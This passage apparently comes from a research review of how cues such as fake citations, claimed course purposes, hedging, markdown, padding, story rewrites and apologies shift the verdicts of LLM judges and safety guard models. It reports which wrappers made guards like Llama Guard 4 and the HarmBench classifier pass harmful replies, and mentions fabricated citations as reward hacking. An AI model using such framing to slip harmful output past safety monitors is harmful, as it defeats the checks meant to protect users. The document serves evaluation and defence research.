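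Their main measure, the robustness rate, is the share of choices that stayed the same when the citation was added. They also ran each judge twice on unaltered pairs, at a temperature of 0.7, and recorded how often its two choices agreed. The difference between these rates is the extra share of choices that changed when the citation was present.

| Judge | Same choice on a rerun (%) | Same choice with a fake citation (%) | Gap (points) |
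|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 66.2 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 78.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4 | 77.9 | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 79.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 84.6 | 1.0 |

With 150 pairs, a gap of six or seven points can arise by chance, so the last two rows are weak evidence of any effect. The other four judges reacted to the citation, ChatGPT most of all.

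These rates measure how sensitive judges are to a fake citation, but not whether the citation helps or hurts a reply. A judge that rejected a reply because of its fake citation would get the same robustness rate as one that came to prefer it, so the averages don't show how much a fake citation raises a score. There are some signs that judges prefer replies with fake citations. In the paper's worked example, the citation is added to the weaker reply, so any change would favour the citation, and in a case study the judge openly favours an answer that cites a fake source.

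The citation's format also mattered. Invented web addresses affected all six judges less than invented quotations or book references did. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and models encounter them often.

### References that lower a score

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to use the supposed preference to raise a model's benchmark score. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with answers from an older GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the altered answers came from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

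They added references in two ways. In the cruder version, they sorted the questions into 11 subjects, such as web development, collected real references for each subject, and appended the matching list to every answer. In the other, they chose five to seven references to suit GPT-4's answer to the same question, then spread them through the text in a formal citation style.

The first version lowered the model's score by 49% and the second by 48%. In many of its explanations, GPT-4o-mini described the citations as unnecessary. When Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of a stronger model's answers, the same judge lowered that model's score by only 13%.

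The percentages may exaggerate the size of the effect. In the paper's main results, under a different judge, a similar Llama model wins only 4.3% of its comparisons, and halving a score that low removes about two points. The references in the cruder version were also real, so that version tests padding more than fabrication. Under the benchmark's standard instructions, answers should be helpful, relevant and concise, and a list of loosely related reading is neither relevant nor concise. GPT-4o-mini may have been applying those instructions, but it also scored answers 63% lower when a rewriter had made them as short as possible, so concision can't have counted for much.

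Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested how citing an invented source affects LLM judges that compare the safety of replies. They expected the citation to make judges favour a reply, because safe replies about misinformation often cite a source. They added an opening line that credited an encyclopedia and academic research, and a closing reference to a made-up website about online safety. The table shows the effect in both of their tests, with negative numbers where the judge favoured the reply less.

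| Judge | Fake source, tie detection | Fake source, win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | −3 | −5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | −7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7 | −5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −9 | −5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −10 | −3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −16 | −5 |
| Llama 3 70B | −19 | 0 |
| Command R | −48 | −8 |

No judge clearly favoured the fake source. Excluding Command R, the average was −7 points in tie detection and −3 in the win-rate test, so most judges marked it down slightly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant leave the reason open.

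Command R's 48 points may reflect a tendency to penalize any preamble, which is at least as likely as a strong objection to fake authority. The judge penalized an opening apology almost exactly as much in both tests, and both the apology and the fake authority add text before the reply. The offer of further help, which comes only at the end, barely affected its judgments. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation.

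For GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the fake source mattered slightly more when the replies came from different models than when they were two copies of one reply. Apologies, by contrast, always had a much smaller effect when the replies came from different models. The two judges may have recognised the copies as equally safe and called a tie, but counted the source against a reply when comparing it with a different one.

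Every reply contained the same cue, a reference to a website about online safety. About half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, and in most of those the reference is irrelevant to the reply. The experiment shows that a stock reference doesn't make a reply look safer, but it didn't test how a safety judge would respond to a plausible source written to fit the subject.

### Real citations and how many there are

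A judge might also respond to how many sources a reply cites, or how varied they are. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied this using citations that occurred naturally in systems' answers to scientific questions. Its main data set has 12,249 pairs of answers, with preferences from 102 researchers who could open the cited papers. Four open models judged the same pairs without access to the papers. Their instructions listed appropriate use of citations among the criteria.

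Hou and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts which of two answers wins from the differences between them. It separates the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer draws evenly on many sources and low when it cites a few repeatedly. It also controls for length and the amount of unique content. They report each result as the change in an answer's chance of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature.

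More diverse citations raised an answer's chance by 1.8 points with the human researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four models. A larger number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points with the researchers, 2.1 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic-70B, and had no significant effect with the other two models. Skywork-Critic is the only one of the four models trained specifically to judge replies.

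This is a correlation across existing answers, so another quality that accompanies diverse sourcing could explain part of it. It is still hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more citations earn more points. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built an evaluator that does follow such a rule. It used only surface features of the citations, without checking whether the cited work existed, and it rated the output of models trained as assistants above that of raw base models 86% of the time. The assistants fabricated far more citations. Naboulsi then held the number of citations fixed and found that the evaluator had been rewarding quantity. An evaluator that counts sources without checking them is therefore easy to fool, but Skywork-Critic's 12.8-point penalty shows that a trained judge need not work that way.

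### False answers with invented sources

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for the original warning. It introduces one benchmark for authority and one for confidence, each with 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. One answer in each pair is true and the other is false. The judge must pick the true one and cannot call a tie, so a judge that guessed would be wrong half the time.

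For the authority benchmark, a language model rewrote each false answer to include invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon. In one pair, the false answer credits a made-up 2021 paper with the finding that phones die if charged past 100%, and the true answer says that nothing in particular happens. For the confidence benchmark, the false answers became statements of absolute certainty without any source. These are the error rates under an ordinary judging prompt:

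| Judge | Errors, authority benchmark | Errors, confidence benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.2% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.0% | 7.2% |

Gemma's accuracy on the authority benchmark was close to chance. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026, chose the false answer in 106 of the 500 pairs. Yin and colleagues found that warning the judge about authority cues corrected many of these errors.

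The benchmark does not isolate the effect of citations, though, because the rewriter also made the true answers casual or hedged while embellishing the false ones. In one published pair, the true answer ends with the speaker admitting to not being totally sure. The judges' errors therefore reflect both changes. Yin and colleagues also don't report how often the judges erred on the pairs before rewriting, and some of those questions may have been hard for the judges anyway.

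Like the authority benchmark, the confidence benchmark draws on TruthfulQA and makes the true answers sound doubtful, but the judges made far fewer errors on it, with a gap of at least 20 points for every judge. Hard questions and doubtful wording are therefore unlikely to explain most of the authority errors. Something specific to the authority rewrites, presumably the citations, must account for much of the gap.

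A citation may change the claim itself. "Phones die if overcharged" is false, but "a 2021 paper documented that phones die if overcharged" is a statement about a paper, and a judge without a search engine can't be certain that no such paper exists. The clearest example is a question about which link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. The answer marked false states that Wakefield documented a link between vaccination and autism in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. That paper was real, although the journal later retracted it as fraudulent, and the answer describes roughly what it claimed. A judge that chose this answer was wrong about vaccines but may have been answering the question as worded. Yin and colleagues checked 50 examples of each type by hand and concluded that the rewrites kept the original content, a looser standard than the byte-for-byte match used for wrappers.

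A cleaner experiment would show the judge four versions of each pair, with or without the citation, and with or without the degraded true answer. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) similarly crosses true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, but it measures how often models hallucinate, not how they judge.

### Why a source helps in one test and hurts in another

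A citation may affect a judge mainly as evidence that a claim is true, which would explain most of these results. Yin and colleagues asked the judge whether claims were true and gave it only the citation to add to its own knowledge. If the judge is unsure of the fact, the citation can decide its answer. Judges with less knowledge should then be easier to mislead, and Gemma, the smaller of the two open models, did make the most errors.

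The questions in Arena-Hard-Auto are mostly practical, and many are about programming. A reader can assess code without references, so adding them does little except lengthen the answer. For a safety judge, the truth of a reply is usually irrelevant, since accurate instructions for causing harm are at least as dangerous as inaccurate ones. The main exception is misinformation, where a fake source arguably counts against the reply.

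The citation's relevance also seems a natural explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. Feuer and colleagues gained only one percentage point by replacing a generic list with selected references. But they selected the references based on GPT-4's answers and added them to text from a much weaker model, so the references may still have been a poor match. The citations in the authority benchmark are inside the sentence that makes the claim, a much closer fit than in either version.

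Differences between judges also matter. GPT-4o-mini marked references down in both experiments that included it, one on quality and one on safety. GPT-4o was among the more sensitive judges in Ye and colleagues' test, and it mildly disfavoured the fake source in the safety comparison. These two findings do not conflict, because the first does not show whether GPT-4o favoured or disfavoured references.

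The studies also differ in what they compared the altered answers with. Feuer and colleagues used unaltered answers from GPT-4, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also used unaltered answers, but Yin and colleagues deliberately weakened the competing answer. A cue that wins against a weakly worded correct answer might lose to a plainly stated one, so Yin and colleagues' error rates shouldn't be taken as the effect of adding a citation to an ordinary reply.

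### A claimed legitimate purpose

Claiming that a university course needs the material is another way to invoke authority. The claim describes who will read the reply and why, but doesn't support the reply's accuracy. A safety judge has more reason to take this into account than a footnote, because moderation policies make allowances for education and research.

Zhou and colleagues tested claimed authority by prefacing 300 harmful replies with a statement that the material was for an accredited university course in cybersecurity.

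| Judge | Flip rate with the course claim (%) | Noise floor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter rubric | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Llama Guard 4 was the only judge that the preface clearly affected. Thirty-four of its verdicts changed from unsafe to safe and one changed the other way, which raised its misses from 23 to 56 of the 300 harmful replies, or from about 8% to 19%. When Zhou and colleagues scored the altered replies three times, 11.9% of the correct verdicts flipped in every run, so an operator couldn't fix the problem by rerunning the guard.

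GPT-4o-mini had the opposite weakness. It barely reacted to the course claim, but a refusal placed before the harmful text often misled it. A judge's response to one of these cues is therefore a poor guide to its response to the other. Not every guard model is vulnerable to the course claim, which did not shift gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's judgments beyond its noise floor.

Llama Guard 4 does not seem to have assessed whether the claimed teaching purpose fit the reply. The preface flipped 35% of the guard's correct verdicts on privacy violations and 33% on disinformation, subjects that a cybersecurity course would at most touch on, but none on malware and hacking, which such a course might cover. A reasoned allowance for teaching should have produced something closer to the reverse pattern. However, malware replies often contain code, and the guard's confidence in those verdicts may have been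 too high for any preface to change them.

Llama Guard 4's flip rate was similar (10% to 15%) for all four chatbots that wrote the replies, so borderline replies are a less convincing explanation here than they were for GPT-4o-mini and the refusal opening.

An operator that wants to make allowances for students has to learn who is a student from something other than the chatbot's reply, such as a university-registered account.

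Llama Guard 4 provides better evidence than Gao's small models that a claimed purpose alone can sway a judge, because a disclaimer barely affected Llama Guard 4, while even irrelevant pleasantries swayed Gao's models.

### Confident and hedged answers

Hedging means softening a statement with phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" or "it seems". In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested how hedging affects the scores language models give in job interviews. They collected 100 interview questions and paired each with two answers that had the same content, one hedged and one confident. Seven models scored the answers on a five-point rubric, with one answer per prompt. Each model scored 20 ten-question interviews in each style.

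The hedged answers averaged 2.610 and the confident ones 3.276, and every model scored the hedged answers lower. The models also recommended more often that the hedging candidate should not advance, or should advance only with reservations. The paper's abstract states that hedged answers received ratings 25.6% lower, but the two averages give a reduction of about 20%:

$$\frac{3.276-2.610}{3.276}=0.203$$

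Dividing the same difference by the hedged average gives 25.5%, so the abstract probably reports how much higher the confident score was.

Kharchenko and colleagues read the models' explanations for 132 hiring decisions and found complaints about missing detail in those for 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. They take the similar counts as a sign that both sets of answers were equally detailed. But the content was supposed to be identical, and the complaint was still somewhat more common for hedged answers, so the judges may have mistaken hedging for a lack of substance in a few cases. That would help explain the penalty for hedging.

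It is debatable whether this penalty is an error. Interviewers normally assess how well a candidate communicates, and some would consider a confident manner relevant to the job. Kharchenko and colleagues object that women hedge slightly more than men in professional settings, so the penalty could disadvantage women for how they speak. That is a strong argument against using such a judge for hiring. But the study is a less clear test of cue sensitivity than one in which style has no bearing on the correct verdict.

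The confidence benchmark of Yin and colleagues tests judges on questions of fact. Each pair sets a false answer worded with certainty against a true one worded with doubt. This wording misled Claude Opus 4.6 in only 1% of pairs and the other two judges in 7% to 8%. Combining the two cues is less of a problem here than in the authority benchmark. If both push the judge towards the false answer, neither alone should have a larger effect than the two together, so the upper limit for each cue is roughly 1% to 8%, depending on the judge.

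The results probably differ from those of the hiring study because the judges could check more of the answers for themselves. A model that has learned in training that hair does not grow after death can reject the opposite claim, however firmly it is stated. It has no such information about whether a candidate is good at resolving conflicts, so the manner of the answer becomes part of the evidence. The judges in the factual test are also newer and may be better. The two studies share no judge or task, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

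The judging format could also affect the results. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark in which judges either grade a single answer to a factual question or compare two replies to an instruction. The answers and replies contain phrases that express how certain the speaker is. Comparing the formats matters for safety work because a filter processes one reply at a time, while many rankings use pairs.

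### Doubt about facts and caution about harm

Cautious language seems to have opposite effects in the two kinds of judging. It lowered the job candidates' scores by about a fifth, while an apology made a reply look safer to nine of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 judges. But a candidate who says "I think" expresses doubt about whether the answer is right, while a chatbot's apology or warning of danger expresses reluctance to give the answer and need not imply any doubt about the facts.

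People often hedge when they don't know something, so a quality judge that has learned from human writing has some basis for treating doubt as a sign of a poor answer. A safety judge likewise has some basis for associating apologies with refusals. These clues mislead when a knowledgeable speaker hedges out of politeness, or when a chatbot apologises and then complies.

All seven models in the hiring study penalized doubt, but safety judges favor caution much less consistently. Some ignore apologies and disclaimers, or become stricter because of them. The asymmetry is therefore a tendency of some judges, and it would be unwise to assume that an untested judge shares it.

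The experiments described so far do not show how safety judges respond to factual doubt. None of Zhou and colleagues' nine wrappers or Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's five cues changes how certain a harmful reply sounds about its facts. The evidence on citations is limited to one stock reference, used in pairwise comparisons with judges from 2023 and 2024. None of Zhou and colleagues' wrappers adds a source, so their guard models were not tested on citations.

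Results from quality judges can't fill this gap, because even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Hedging might make dangerous instructions look less useful, which would lower their harm score. Confident wording might make the same instructions look more complete and so more harmful, in which case safety judges would penalize a style that quality judges reward. On the human scoring scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, expressed doubt slightly lowers a compliant reply's score but does not make the reply harmless, so adding "I think" before each step should not change a yes-or-no verdict.

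## Markdown, lists, length and narrative style

Layout, length and narrative voice affect a whole reply, so testing them usually means rewriting it. Several LLM judges of quality strongly prefer formatted text. Research on safety judges has mostly not examined formatting, and its clearest result is about harmful replies written as stories.

### Quality judges and markdown

Markdown is a plain-text notation that uses asterisks for bold type, number signs for headings and hyphens for list items. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether LLM judges prefer markdown to plain prose when the content is the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, each in both markdown and plain prose. Five judges, including Flash, compared the two versions and could call a tie. The markdown version came first in the original comparisons, so Soumik repeated them with the order reversed and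 averaged the results.

The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose:

$$b = P(\text{prefers markdown}) - P(\text{prefers prose})$$

The score runs from −1 to +1. It is the net win rate in tie detection on a different scale, so +0.76 corresponds to 76 points. The table gives each judge's score overall and by subject.

| Judge | Overall | Mathematics | Factual questions | Coding | Following instructions | Creative writing |
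|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.85 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. GPT-4o's overall score is low partly because it leaned towards markdown for factual questions but towards prose for creative writing. Each subject has only ten questions, judged in both orders, so small differences between cells mean little.

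The judges' preference for markdown was strongest in the subjects where formatting is most useful, which makes it harder to call the whole preference a bias. Headings and code blocks can help someone follow a technical answer, but they do little for a short story. As in tie detection, even a slight preference could produce a score of +1.00, so the experiment doesn't show how often markdown would win against a better answer in plain prose. Soumik also reports no separate check that the two versions of each answer had the same content.

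Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. Style scores correlated with overall scores at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This is not evidence about markdown, because the instructions defined good style as varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and told judges to penalise unnecessary or long lists. A judge that followed those instructions would have penalised some of the formatting that Soumik's judges preferred. The correlation could also arise if a judge formed one general impression of an answer and used it for both ratings.

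### What two human annotators can establish

To find out whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs, choosing the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time overall, one of them 63% and the other 50%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who had chosen the first answer in all 30 pairs.

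The 95% confidence interval around 57% runs from roughly 44% to 70%. It treats the 60 decisions as independent and does not account for differences between readers. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than if they had chosen at random. Soumik also knew the purpose of the study, and shuffling the answers could not hide which one had the headings and bullets.

The check is good evidence that readers don't necessarily choose markdown nine times out of ten. It is too small to estimate how often readers in general would choose it, so the exact gaps Soumik calculates between each judge and the human figure deserve little weight. Llama's 73% looks close to the top of the human interval, but this comparison understates its preference for markdown because Llama called ties on most of the other pairs, whereas the annotators recorded none. When Llama did pick a side, it chose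 markdown 22 times out of 23.

Another difference is that the annotators saw rendered headings and bold type, while a language model receives the asterisks and number signs as text. The look of the page therefore does not explain why a judge favours markdown.

### Formatting and votes in a public arena

A much larger set of human choices comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 of these votes, covering 116 models. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, and added the formatting differences between the two answers:

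$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here β is a model's strength, Δ is the difference between the answers in one feature, measured in standard deviations, and γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The function σ converts the total into a probability.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning (95% confidence interval 16.0% to 22.4%). For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The increases were smaller for headings (9.1%), lists (6.6%) and emoji (3.5%), and code blocks had no detectable association with votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues also accounted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, using the 127,092 votes with complete data, the increase for bold text fell to 11.0% and the increase for lists was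 no longer significant. Long answers tend to have more of every kind of formatting, so the figures for individual features are not very reliable.

These figures do not show that adding bold text to an answer wins votes, because the competing answers also differed in accuracy, completeness and other qualities that the analysis could not measure. The strength terms account for lasting differences between models, and leaving them out of the full analysis raises the figure for bold text from 11.0% to 29.1%. But the terms cannot account for a model using more bold text when its answer is well organised.

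Zilinskas and colleagues looked for signs that formatting was misleading voters. If it were, adjusting the ranking for formatting should make it agree better with capability benchmarks. Agreement was slightly lower after the adjustment on all seven benchmarks, but none of the differences was statistically clear, and each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models. These results don't support the idea that formatting is pure bias, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

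Bold text was much more strongly associated with votes after a single exchange than with votes after several. In the analysis of formatting alone, it was associated with a 30.1% increase in the odds of winning a vote after one exchange and a 7.4% increase after several. Voters may rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's work. They also choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

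Settling the matter would take an experiment that changes the formatting but not the content. Soumik's check with two annotators is a very small experiment of that kind. Both sources suggest that people modestly prefer formatted answers, so a judge that imitated people would also have some preference for markdown. The two Gemini judges and Claude Sonnet 4 seem to have a much stronger preference than that.

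### Longer replies with and without more content

Researchers commonly expect LLM judges to favour long replies. This is hard to test because a longer reply usually contains more information, which may be what the judge prefers. Soumik separated length from information with two tests. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 by elaborating without adding new facts. In the second, a program cut long answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was more complete.

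All five judges did well on the shortened answers, each correctly choosing the complete version in 88% to 100% of 25 pairs. They disagreed about the padded answers. On a bias score where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. The paper's summary claims include one that every model preferred the shorter answer, but its own results contradict this.

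In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so the preferred "longer" answer was sometimes the one without the padding. Some of the padding may also have made an answer easier to understand, even though it added no facts.

Safety judges mostly don't share the preference for longer replies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used Command R to lengthen replies without changing their meaning. In the win-rate test, none of their 11 judges moved by more than 2.5 points, and none moved noticeably in favour of the longer replies. Tie detection showed stronger preferences, but usually against the longer copy. GPT-4 Turbo disfavoured it by 25 points, Mixtral 8x7B by 22 and GPT-4o by 14. Llama 3 70B favoured it by 8, as did Command R, which had written the longer copies.

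Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the difference from earlier results to controlling for meaning. In the older experiments, a longer reply could also be a better one, so a judge's choice reflected both the extra words and what they contributed. Rewording a reply without adding information largely removes the effect of content, and the remaining effect of length is small.

Control over meaning cannot explain the whole difference, though, because three of Soumik's quality judges still preferred padded answers that contained no new facts. The judge's task probably matters too. Elaboration can plausibly make an explanation more helpful, but it is no reason to think a reply is safer. GPT-4o was the only judge used in both experiments, and it showed no preference for length in either. The other judges may have had different preferences to begin with.

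The rewrites also did not fully preserve meaning. In the paper's own example, the original reply called the evidence for a conspiracy theory "clear", while the wordier copy called it "irrefutable". A judge could reasonably consider the second version slightly worse, so the slight bias against wordier copies may in some cases be a response to stronger wording. A reader checking the rewrites for new information could easily miss such a change in emphasis.

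### Harmful replies rewritten as lists, news and stories

The restyling experiment by Eiras and colleagues is the main evidence on how the style of a whole reply affects safety judges. It tested four open models trained to detect harm: HarmBench's classifier, ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful and 50 safe replies each judge misclassified before and after restyling. These counts are converted from the published rates.

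| Judge and type of error | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, harmful replies missed | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| HarmBench classifier, false alarms | 11 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma, harmful replies missed | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| ShieldGemma, false alarms | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard, harmful replies missed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| WildGuard, false alarms | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
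| Llama Guard 3, harmful replies missed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3, false alarms | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The story style raised the false acceptance rate by 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's rise as 0.12, but its table shows a rise from 0.02 to 0.12.) Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter, with one fewer miss and three more false alarms.

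The three judges that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The story form seems to have made harmful replies harder to recognise and also made the judges more likely to call any reply safe. WildGuard's missed harm rose sixfold, but its overall accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because fewer false alarms partly offset the extra misses. An operator who looked only at accuracy could overlook the increase in missed harm.

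Some of these changes could be chance, but the totals allow a rough check. HarmBench's classifier went from 6 misses to 18, so at least 12 of its verdicts changed (if all were new misses) and at most 24 (if it missed 18 replies it had caught before and caught all 6 it had missed). The McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so the effect is probably real. The range for ShieldGemma is 0.002 to 0.15, which is inconclusive, and the range for WildGuard is 0.06 to 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standard. These p-values are not corrected for testing several judges and styles.

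A judge that resists an added sentence may still misjudge a reply rewritten in another genre. In Gao's experiment, adding a refusal sentence flipped only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's correct verdicts, but rewriting the whole reply as a story tripled the number of harmful replies it missed. The classifier may treat instructions in a story as a description of what happens to a character, though the rewriting may also have removed some harmful detail.

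The news style had less effect. It raised the HarmBench classifier's misses from 6 to 12, but changed the other three judges' misses by at most one. If rewriting by a language model were enough to confuse the judges, the news versions should have caused more misses. This is some evidence that narrative itself matters. A stricter test would include a neutral rewrite that kept the original style.

Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks on the judges, and the worst of these made one judge pass every harmful reply.

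### Markdown and safety verdicts

The bullet-point version is the closest thing to a test of how markdown affects safety judges. It raised accuracy by two points for HarmBench's classifier and by one point for each of the other three judges. On a set of 100 replies, that is only one or two more correct verdicts per judge, too few to establish a real improvement. Across the four judges, the total number of harmful replies missed fell from 34 to 33.

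That result suggests that, for these four judges, a bulleted layout probably causes far fewer misses than a story does. Layout may still have some effect. Chatbots often answer requests for instructions with numbered lists, so many of the original replies may already have looked much like the rewritten ones. The list instruction also leaves out most markdown features, including bold type, headings and tables.

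Other experiments on safety judges don't test the effect of formatting. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant told Command R to keep the formatting of each reply when making it longer, so their length results don't show whether formatting matters. None of the nine wrappers that Zhou and colleagues tested changes the formatting either.

Layout could matter under their general rubric, which directs the judge to consider content and not tone but also includes a question about concrete steps. Steps are easier to recognise in a numbered list than in a paragraph, so a rubric judge might flag the list more readily. Markdown would then count against a harmful reply, the opposite of its effect on most quality judges. A judge that took tidy formatting as a sign of a good reply might instead pass the harmful one. No experiment described here shows whether either effect occurs.

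The scores of +0.40 to +0.76 from Soumik's quality judges therefore cannot predict how the same models would treat formatted text when judging safety. Even the direction of the effect could differ. Markdown would be easy to test properly, because a program can remove the asterisks and number signs from a harmful reply without changing a word.

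## Why judges respond to cues, and what makes them respond less

A judge may respond to a cue because the cue usually accompanies safe or good replies, because its grading instructions are loose enough to let the cue affect its verdict, or because parts of its network respond to style regardless of content. All three can apply to the same judge. Each explanation suggests a remedy, and researchers have tried most of them, though more often on quality judges than on safety judges. Several reduce the effect of a cue, but none removes every effect.

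### Apologies as evidence

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain the preference for apologies by suggesting that a judge that has seen many apologetic refusals learns to associate apologies with safety and treats them as evidence of it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 80% of safe replies and 10% of unsafe replies contain an apology. A judge reads the body of a reply and puts the probability that it is unsafe at 0.90. If the judge then counts an apology as separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives

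$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{apology})=\frac{0.10\times0.90}{0.10\times0.90+0.80\times0.10}=\frac{0.09}{0.17}\approx0.53$$

The one-sentence apology moves the judge from fairly confident to almost undecided. A judge that flags anything above 0.50 would still flag this reply, but it would pass any apologetic reply whose body alone had put the probability below about 0.89. A reply that started at 0.99 would fall only to 0.93. On this account, apologies should mostly change verdicts on replies that the judge already found doubtful. This may be one reason the refusal opening flipped many more verdicts on some kinds of harm than on others.

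The apology is informative only because it is more common in safe replies. If every reply contained one, both percentages would be 100% and the probability would stay where it was:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{apology})=\frac{1\times0.90}{1\times0.90+1\times0.10}=0.90$$

A judge whose weights are fixed can't make this adjustment by itself, so it keeps treating apologies as a sign of safety even if harmful replies come to contain them as often as safe ones do.

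In this calculation, the judge applies Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly treats the apology and the body as independent clues. Apologies accompany safe replies because a chatbot that refuses usually leaves out the harmful content. Once the judge has read harmful instructions in the body, the apology is no further evidence of whether the reply contains them. A judge that graded only the content would have stayed at 0.90.

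The penalty for fake citations doesn't fit this account neatly. If judges had learned that safe replies often cite sources, they would have favoured the fake source. Perhaps they had learned that citations accompany risky answers, or perhaps the correlation holds only for misinformation. Without a count of citations in the judges' training data, these are guesses, and an explanation that can fit either result after the fact doesn't predict much. Command R's tendency to mark down apologies raises the same problem.

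Position is even harder to explain as a learned sign of safety, because the order of two replies is arbitrary. Yet in the win-rate test, Claude 3 Haiku favoured whichever reply came second by 29 points, and GPT-4o mini did so by 23. Both shifts are larger than any an apology caused. Learned correlation is a good explanation for the apology result, but it can't be the only reason judges respond to cues unrelated to safety.

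A direct test would be to train the same judge twice, once on ordinary data and once on data in which safe and unsafe replies apologise equally often. None of the experiments on safety judges described here did this. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest an easier change, asking the judge a narrower question than which reply is safer, such as whether a reply contains misinformation. They did not test that either, but a later experiment with two rubrics tested something similar.

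### One model, two rubrics

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the same replies under two rubrics. Under the general rubric, a refusal placed before harmful text flipped 19.9% of the model's correct verdicts. Under a shorter rubric, in the style of the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT, it flipped 1.7%, or five verdicts. The flip rate also fell to zero for the milder cues, from 4.8% for the passage of ethical reflection and from 2.8% for the disclaimer.

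The general rubric already warned about replies that refuse and then comply, and told the judge to grade content, not tone. The shorter rubric omitted that warning and, in one sentence, told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only whether specific, convincing, actionable harmful content was present. Both rubrics required the same two yes-or-no answers, first on refusal and then on harm, and neither allowed an explanation.

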